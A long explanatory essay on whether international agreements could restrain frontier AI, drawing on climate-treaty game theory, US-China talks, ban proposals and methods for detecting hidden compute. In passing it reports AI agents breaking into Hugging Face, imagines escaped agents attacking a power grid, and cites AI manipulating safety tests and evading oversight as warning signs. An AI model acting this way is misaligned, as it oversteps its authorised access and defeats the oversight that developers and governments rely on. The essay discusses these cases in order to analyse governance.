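Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China and India accepted no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries alone, and the United States never ratified. Canada ratified, exceeded its limit and announced its withdrawal in 2011, which its environment minister said would save about C$14 billion. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits and some because Soviet-era industry had collapsed after 1990. But Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the UN Environment Programme's latest annual report, reports that world emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, which amounts to a rise of about half.

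The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, but the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the second departure would cancel 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming.

Countries emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. The Paris goal is to keep warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but UNEP now says warming will exceed 1.5°C for at least some decades. To limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, and their pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%. Warming would reach 2.6°C this century if they kept those pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously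 short' on climate action* (2026). Under current policies it would reach 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

It is fair to say that Kyoto failed to curb world emissions, but the record since Paris is more mixed. Since 2016, emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year, down from 1.7%. Had they kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher in 2025. But even if countries kept their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, according to UNEP text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

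It is unclear how much of the slowdown Paris caused, because the pandemic also cut emissions for a while, China's building boom ended, and solar power became cheap. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP gives the agreement a key role in lowering the projections, but UNEP is hardly a neutral judge of a UN agreement. The American departure is better evidence, since any country cutting emissions only because others did would then have had a reason to stop. Carbon Brief noted in 2025 that UNEP expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the effect of recent American policy reversals. Many countries seem to have continued because clean energy had become worth buying for its own sake.

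### Why voluntary treaties tend to stay small

The economist Scott Barrett set out the basic difficulty in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A self-enforcing agreement is one that each member prefers to keep even though no higher authority can compel it to.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each can make one cut in its emissions, which costs that country 2.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 2.5 for a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each pays 2.5 and receives 10, for a net gain of 7.5.

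Countries that sign a treaty choose together what is best for the group. If each emissions cut costs 2.5 and brings each member 1, two members would not cut, because they would gain only 2 in total from each cut, but three would, because they would gain 3.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
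| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

A treaty with three members is stable because if one left, the other two would stop cutting emissions, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. But a fourth country has no reason to join, since it gets 3 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member. Larger treaties are unstable for the same reason. A country that left a treaty of ten would save 2.5 and lose a benefit of only 1, because the other nine would keep cutting emissions. The ten countries end up with a combined 22.5 out of a possible 75.

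Barrett also found that treaties fall furthest short of full cooperation when cooperation would achieve the most. If a cut cost 1.5 instead of 2.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but the stable treaty would have only two members and yield 17. If a cut cost 9.5, all ten countries would join, but they would gain only 5.

The model leaves out fairness, reputation and the possibility of punishing a country that quits. But it explains the Kyoto Protocol fairly well, since the countries that expected to pay the most stayed out or left. The Paris Agreement, with nearly 200 members, avoided the problem by letting each country decide what to offer.

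### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main exception. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and the protocol's members agreed to phase them out. Every country eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, explain that when an outsider loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free-riding, every country wants to join if it expects the others to. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, like the stag hunt between firms.

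In the ten-country example, suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.25, and ignore what they cost the members. With nine members, an outsider gets a benefit of 9 but loses 2.25 in trade, leaving it with 6.75. It would get 7.5 by joining, so it joins. With only three members, an outsider loses 0.75 and still prefers to stay out. Once there are seven members, each remaining country gains by joining. The negotiators in Montreal dealt with this by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no early member had to bear the costs with only a few others.

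Trade restrictions were one of several reasons the Montreal Protocol worked. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest were developing substitutes. The benefits to a rich country's own people, mainly fewer skin cancers, were large enough to justify action even if other countries did little. Rich members also paid poorer ones to switch. Fossil fuels, by contrast, go into almost everything countries trade, so restrictions strong enough to force a country into a climate treaty would also badly hurt the treaty's members.

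AI seems closer to CFCs in some of these respects, because few companies do the dangerous work and they depend on imported parts. But AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of the CFC substitutes, which would be a way of building AI that was demonstrably safer and almost as useful. A country that had it would give up little by signing a treaty.

### Whether fear of a catastrophe can hold a treaty together

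In the ten-country example, each cut does the same amount of good. With AI, many people instead fear a threshold, a level of capability beyond which control is suddenly lost. A threshold can help negotiators. When countries are close to a known one, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, because a country that broke the agreement would push everyone past the threshold, itself included.

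Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, students announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither of them binding.

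With a threshold of exactly 150 chips, the obvious plan is for each student to give 15, at a cost of €6. A student who gave nothing while the others kept to the plan would save €6 and lose €15.75. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold, and the other two each failed because one student gave far less than promised. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

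In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the students had contributed, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Each €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the student who contributed it, plus the usual five cents, so the student lost 80 cents. The chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed. The average group contributed 77 chips. Nine of ten groups had no chance of avoiding the disaster, and the tenth had a 7% chance. Making the loss uncertain as well changed little.

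Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R. With a loss of X, a chip price of c and a direct benefit of b to each player, buying the chip is worthwhile when

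X/R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X/(c − b).

Here that is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The theory therefore predicts that groups will cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide and fail when it is 20.

| Threshold | Outcome for the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 removed all risk; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance of escape | 80% |
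| 140–160 | All suffered disaster | 55% |
| 135–165 | All suffered disaster | 46% |
| 100–200 | 9 had no chance of escape; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results fit the prediction closely. Widening the range of uncertainty by five chips on each side turned frequent success into complete failure. When the range was wide, students still talked about the collective goal, but they used their pledges mainly to persuade others to give. The pattern resembles the Paris Agreement, under which countries share a target, pledge less than it requires and then adopt policies that fall short of their pledges.

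An uncertain threshold still seems to encourage more cooperation than none. A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cites evidence that people contribute more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they think the damage is gradual.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, and some experts doubt that any such point is near. This uncertainty could make cooperation harder, but the formula also depends on the size of the loss. If disaster had cost each student €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, wide enough to include the 100–200 range, and the theory says groups could then have cooperated. So governments that truly believed the alternative was extinction might hold back despite not knowing where the threshold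 was. Nobody has run that version of the experiment, and the students all knew that the threshold existed and how much they would lose, while governments do not agree on either point.

### Where AI differs from greenhouse gases

A climate treaty needs cuts from dozens of countries, but nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. Having fewer players helps only if each is larger and so bears more of the harm it causes. In Barrett's example, the stable treaty would have three members whether there were ten countries or a hundred. But if the ten countries merged into two blocs of five, each bloc would gain 5 from every cut that cost it 2.5, so both would cut without a treaty. The United States and China together produce about two-fifths of the world's output, so they would bear much of the economic cost of a global disaster.

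Some climate negotiators have also sought agreement among a few countries first. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, describe growing interest in making such deals before a universal one. Many people saw the joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions before the Paris conference as an attempt to draw other countries in. A US–China agreement on AI could do more, because it would immediately cover most of the dangerous work.

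The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Countries that controlled this supply chain could deny chips to any country that refused to join a treaty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members.

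The United States has already used much of that leverage to stay ahead of China, restricting chip sales whatever China does about safety. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy with a licence, and in November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A threat works only if the threatened country can avoid the punishment by complying. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for a safety agreement, but it would give up part of its lead. The offer also loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own industry, which he thought was many years behind.

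AI is also harder to agree on because a country could gain more by cheating. Cheating on a climate treaty gets a country slightly cheaper energy, while cheating on an AI treaty might get it a lasting military advantage, which grows if everyone else complies. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the plausible gain "tremendous" and any treaty vulnerable to it. He proposes that countries and companies publicly agree that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. Part of the enforcement would come from the new system itself. A system that had learned ordinary human ideas about treachery might refuse to reward the people who broke their word to build it, and building one that had not learned them would be foolish anyway. This might worry a cautious cheat, but it would not stop the governments most likely to cheat, which are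 those that believe they could make the system loyal to themselves.

A partial treaty could also achieve much less on AI than the Paris Agreement has on emissions, because AI risk may not add up the way emissions do. If most countries cut emissions and a few refuse, the world still warms less. But if nine developers hold back and a tenth builds an uncontrollable system, the nine may only have delayed the disaster. The same difference weakens the temptation to free-ride. A country that quits a climate treaty can rely on the others' cuts, whereas a country that quits an AI treaty while all the others hold back would bring back the whole danger. It would quit only if it thought the gains were worth that danger, so its decision depends heavily on how large it believes the danger to be.

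That belief is hard to change because, as Miller pointed out, there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Computing power is the usual proxy, but the same amount produces more capable systems every year. With greenhouse gases, countries can at least agree on how far one of them has exceeded an emissions limit.

AI may also leave less time to correct a failed agreement. Countries replaced the Kyoto Protocol with the Paris Agreement 18 years later, and although the delay led to a good deal more warming, they were still able to try again.

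### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Countries issued joint statements about AI risk well before any agreement to limit it. In Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but committed them to little beyond further discussion.

International regulation of AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the week. First, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day António Guterres, the outgoing Secretary-General, asked for "responsible pacing", but Trump refused to accept any global system for governing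 the technology. Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The 22 countries give up little by signing a declaration, since the companies that most need restraining are in countries that led neither effort.

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The governments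 also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation if they believed it. They might not, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have good reason to blame a runaway model. Agreeing in advance on what evidence should accompany a warning would help. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

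Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This extends an understanding from 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

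China's statements have become more worried. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in September 2026 China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Official essays are not policy, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to want the leading country to show restraint. But such essays make it harder to claim that China's leaders have never considered the danger, which is a common argument against trying to negotiate.

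On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China and is far smaller than the UN. However, Britain itself has no binding law for frontier developers, and the list does not include a limit on how fast or how far companies may develop AI.

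None of these agreements requires either power to give up much. In Barrett's terms, they are like emissions cuts that cost a country less than its own share of the benefit, so each side would probably keep them even without a treaty. An agreement to slow AI development would be the first to test whether the two powers will keep a commitment that requires a substantial sacrifice.

### The case for banning superintelligence

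Some campaigners think governments should aim directly for a ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, calls for a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities", especially recursive self-improvement. He also wants every country to require licenses for AI systems before both development and release, and to keep out of its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

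Excluding companies from markets could work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Europe, India and Japan have no frontier developers to match the American ones, but their hundreds of millions of customers would let them make racing less profitable without waiting for the US government to act. The threat of exclusion would be weaker against a government that wanted the technology for its army.

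A ban on development has a practical advantage over a limit on its pace, because any project would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge whether it was moving too fast. People could also keep using the systems they already have, including for medical research, so they would give up less than if AI were stopped altogether.

Supporters are in a hurry partly because treaties take years. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt worried governments might regulate only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. By then, building AGI might take less time than negotiating the treaty. The Hugging Face breach and the mathematical proofs of 2026 could be that moment. If so, that would be a reason to start with a simple prohibition and settle the details later.

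A treaty would be difficult to write, though, because it would have to define superintelligence in a way that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that there was a clear line even between ordinary AI and AGI. The word "superintelligence" has also become less precise now that the US government uses it for all AI. If negotiators set the threshold too high, developers could legally build dangerous systems, while too low a threshold would ban systems that people already rely on.

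The bigger obstacle is that the country in the lead has the most to lose from a ban. The United States would be giving up a prize it expects to win, and it could reasonably suspect that rivals supported the ban because they were behind. Great powers have refused much smaller sacrifices. The United States, China and Russia all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, even though landmines are worth far less to an army than what its generals hope to get from superintelligence.

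As in the race between firms, much depends on how likely disaster is. A ban makes sense to someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable whoever built it, but much less to someone who puts the risk at 5% and fears a rival's victory. Aguirre and Trump disagree more about that risk than about treaties.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an older proposal, by Grant Wilson, for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other dangerous research. If the experts agreed that there was, countries would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. Governments might find it easier to sign before they knew whether the rule would bind them. But the decision would then depend on who chose the experts, and the leading country would fight hard over the appointments.

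### Pacts that need little trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a narrower negotiation, in which the two countries discuss when to slow or stop AI development but not its pace the rest of the time. She expects them to keep disagreeing about surveillance, censorship and the military use of AI, but they share an interest in not losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone build a biological weapon.

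The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power used. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause specified work before reaching that capability. Until then, neither would have to give up anything, which makes the pact easier to sign than a ban.

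Agreed warning signs would partly solve the problem that the students in Magdeburg failed to solve. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, but negotiators can agree on an artificial one well short of it. But an artificial threshold is easier to ignore. The students could have protected themselves completely by contributing 200 chips, and many proposed doing so, but nothing happened to those who then gave less. A country that passed an agreed warning sign might likewise find that nothing bad followed, and conclude that the sign was too cautious.

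The pact would therefore need penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about climate change, and recommend measures such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions instead of relying on fear. For AI, the obvious penalty is that the other side stops holding back. That may be enough between two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities, as it is between two firms that can watch each other. It does little to deter a country that expects to win before its rival can respond. Cutting off a country's access to chips or foreign markets would hurt it more, but the United States and China would each find it expensive to do this to the other.

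Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The United States and China are both members, and neither has to trust the other. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries as risky, so governments usually try to get off the lists. Listing works best against small countries that need foreign banks. A similar system for AI could be effective against a third country that hosted developers fleeing stricter rules, but much less effective against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

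Even a narrow pact could fail when it was needed, since the warning signs would appear when one side was closest to a breakthrough and most tempted to continue. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants detection to be likely enough, and the penalty large enough, that each government does better by complying. If a government would gain $200 billion by cheating and lose $500 billion if caught, a 40% chance of detection is just enough to remove the temptation. If it would gain $2 trillion, even certain detection would not be enough without a larger penalty.

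## Whether a secret AI project could be detected

An AI treaty would not deter a government that expected to cheat undetected. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) made an early version of this objection. He called attempts to give up or regulate dangerous kinds of AI infeasible, and warned that holding back would "empower the worst nations on earth". Inspectors had struggled to verify limits on nuclear weapons even though these require large plants, whereas people could do AI research in a garage. AI research is also harder to spot by satellite than a missile silo, because AI researchers look like other office workers.

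This was a fair description of AI at the time. Two years later, Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the modern boom, on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom. Training a frontier model now takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide.

McGinnis's argument still applies to much of the research that comes before training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the new techniques in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project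 to build a frontier model would eventually need a lot of hardware.

A government might hide a whole AI facility, as countries have hidden weapons plants, or a known company might train or use a forbidden model in a data centre that everyone can see. Inspectors would have to detect both. Satellites can help them find hidden facilities but reveal very little about which models a data centre trains or runs.

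### What a large facility leaves to see

One hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. This is more than the average consumption of 100,000 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 130 megawatts, based on the power rating of Nvidia's servers. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows more for cooling and gives a higher estimate of about 160 megawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip.

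On Parshall's assumptions, Nvidia's newer B200 uses about 2.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would draw 230 megawatts. But each B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so a project that needed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could use B200s drawing only about 100 megawatts.

A site that size leaves other traces too:

| Trace | Who could observe it | What makes it ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
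| Chips | Manufacturers, distributors, customs officers | Dealers resell them, sometimes illegally |
| Electricity | Utilities; satellites, if there are new power lines or substations | Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night |
| Heat | Any country with infrared satellites | Other industries also give off heat |
| Construction | Satellites, planning officials, builders | Many large buildings look alike from above |
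| Cooling and electrical equipment | Suppliers, banks | Ordinary data centres buy the same things |
| Staff | Colleagues, recruiters, foreign intelligence agencies | AI systems now do part of the work |

Foreign governments can photograph a site from space without permission, but they need the utility's cooperation to see electricity records. If the host government is running the project, it can falsify those records.

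*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. That many chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need large chillers or an array of cooling towers, which makes the site recognisable. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because 1,000 chips can be cooled with the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

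The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single project, in which a researcher trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the project didn't test the program on disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment would make it impossible to rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

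### Missing and smuggled chips

Counting chips avoids some of these problems, because only a few companies can make them. Besides the chokepoints at TSMC and ASML, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Auditors could therefore establish how many chips exist, though it is harder to find out where they all went.

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it had located the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would still be unaccounted for, enough in principle for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each. Most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary use by small companies,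 but a treaty inspector couldn't assume that.

Smugglers can move large numbers of chips across a border despite a legal ban. American export controls have barred sales of the H100 to China since 2022. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many H100s would draw nearly 200 megawatts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, think the total smuggled so far is probably between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

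Those ranges are wide because little is known. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for a single year.

This is stronger evidence that export controls leak than that secret projects exist. The smugglers sold to buyers who wanted chips for ordinary commercial reasons, and no public evidence suggests that anyone has gathered the chips in one hidden place. Chinese officials also have little reason to stop people from evading an American export ban, but they would have more reason to enforce limits in a treaty they had negotiated themselves.

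### How quickly the traces shrink

The size of a site can reveal a secret project only if dangerous training continues to need a large one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. Parshall also uses this as the current rate. At that rate, a training run that needs 100 megawatts now would need about 4 megawatts in three years.

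Better hardware shrinks the trace further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the work a chip does per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with better methods, this would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 each year:

| Yearly reduction in power needed | After one year | After three years | Time to fall below 10 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
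| 1.5-fold (methods, if a treaty restricts research) | 67 MW | 30 MW | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold (methods, at today's rate) | 33 MW | 4 MW | 2.1 years |
| 4.8-fold (methods and chips, at today's rates) | 21 MW | 0.9 MW | 1.5 years |

The 1.5-fold rate in the table is an assumption Parshall takes from an earlier study of what might happen under a treaty. Nobody has tried to restrict AI research in this way, so there is no evidence on how well it would work.

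Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven at once. But some of the most important improvements work differently in large training runs than in small ones, so a small secret project may not get the full benefit.

These figures describe how hard it is to reach today's level of ability. A project trying to overtake rivals who were still racing would have to keep growing, and would stay visible for longer. The shrinking trace is therefore a bigger problem for a long pause. If everyone else stops at today's frontier, a cheat needs a model only slightly better than today's best, and building one takes less hardware every year.

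### Many small sites

A developer could also divide a training run among small groups of chips in different places that exchange results only occasionally. No single site would then be large enough to be noticed from space. Parshall examines whether American authorities could find such sites by the electricity the sites use.

Even 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes, and they run day and night. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers were paying for, and reduced annual theft by more than 80%.

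Chips are harder to find if they share an electricity meter with a much larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a group of 16 H100s. But a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 130 such groups working for two years. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group during that time by visiting fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

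The number of inspections needed rises steeply as training becomes more efficient. A run of 10^25 operations needs only about 13 groups, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 inspections a year. If methods keep improving threefold each year, then in about two years a run of this size will achieve what a run of 10^26 achieves now. Parshall also assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

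This is good evidence that a government could catch a private company within its own borders, but weak evidence that it could catch another government, because Parshall assumes inspectors can trust the meters.

### The draft agreement

MIRI's researchers designed their draft treaty to deal with both hidden sites and improving training methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition and jointly control its decisions. Countries would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are strict, since models such as DeepSeek-R1 have already exceeded 10^24 operations and the threshold in California's law is a hundred times higher.

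Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Countries would have 120 days to find and register clusters more powerful than this. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and if they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

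If methods kept improving three-fold each year, three years from now 16 chips could do what 432 can do today, and the limit would have to fall below a single chip to offer the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but argue that the agreement would not last without these restrictions. Inspectors would find research harder to detect than any other banned activity.

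The draft would let a country request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory, because they would be the first members of the council that approves inspections, and the council would act by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, which gives a country no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

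The draft also allows only 20 of these inspections a year in each country. That could be enough if intelligence agencies knew roughly where to look. But 20 visits to sites chosen at random from Parshall's 235,000 would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 130 groups.

Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight schemes from 2024 and 2025, four of which would ban training runs above a set size. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A higher limit is easier to enforce because breaking it takes a larger site, but it also lets developers build more capable models. Koopmanschap and Barten also found that the eight schemes focus more on supervising declared chips than on finding undeclared ones, which they consider the part most likely to fail.

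*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing data centres with their design plans, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips. The paper also proposes collecting records from suppliers of specialised equipment. It says a well-hidden site with good security would still be hard to detect with these methods.

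Some of the tools for enforcing a treaty already exist. Governments have spy satellites, and most American businesses have meters that record their electricity use at least every hour. Epoch AI maps large data centres from satellite images and building permits, though it warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts (404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). But there is no international register of AI chips, and no inspectorate has the right to enter data centres. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that a determined government couldn't easily defeat, so until then a treaty would depend on inspecting data centres in person.

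### A hidden model inside a known company

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. Epoch AI points out that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. OpenAI is well known, but outsiders couldn't tell from its buildings what it was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Power meters can help a little. Parshall cites research showing that training a model and using it produce different patterns of electricity use at a facility. An inspector could therefore notice training at a site that was supposed to be serving customers, but would not learn what the model could do. AI systems doing forbidden research might also look much like systems answering customers' questions.

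AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler method, "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspections could start without new technology. The inspectors would see much more than the outside auditors under the White House Accord.

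One objection is that Chinese inspectors would learn American companies' trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a determined government can steal most of them anyway. This is only partly convincing, because a company that has lost some secrets to spies still has good reason to protect the rest. Scher discusses having software search the records and show inspectors only possible violations, which might be more acceptable, but each side would have to trust the software.

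The companies that run data centres could also monitor their tenants. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government could require those operators to report suspicious training by foreign customers. Such reports would reveal little about a Chinese company that used its own data centre in China.

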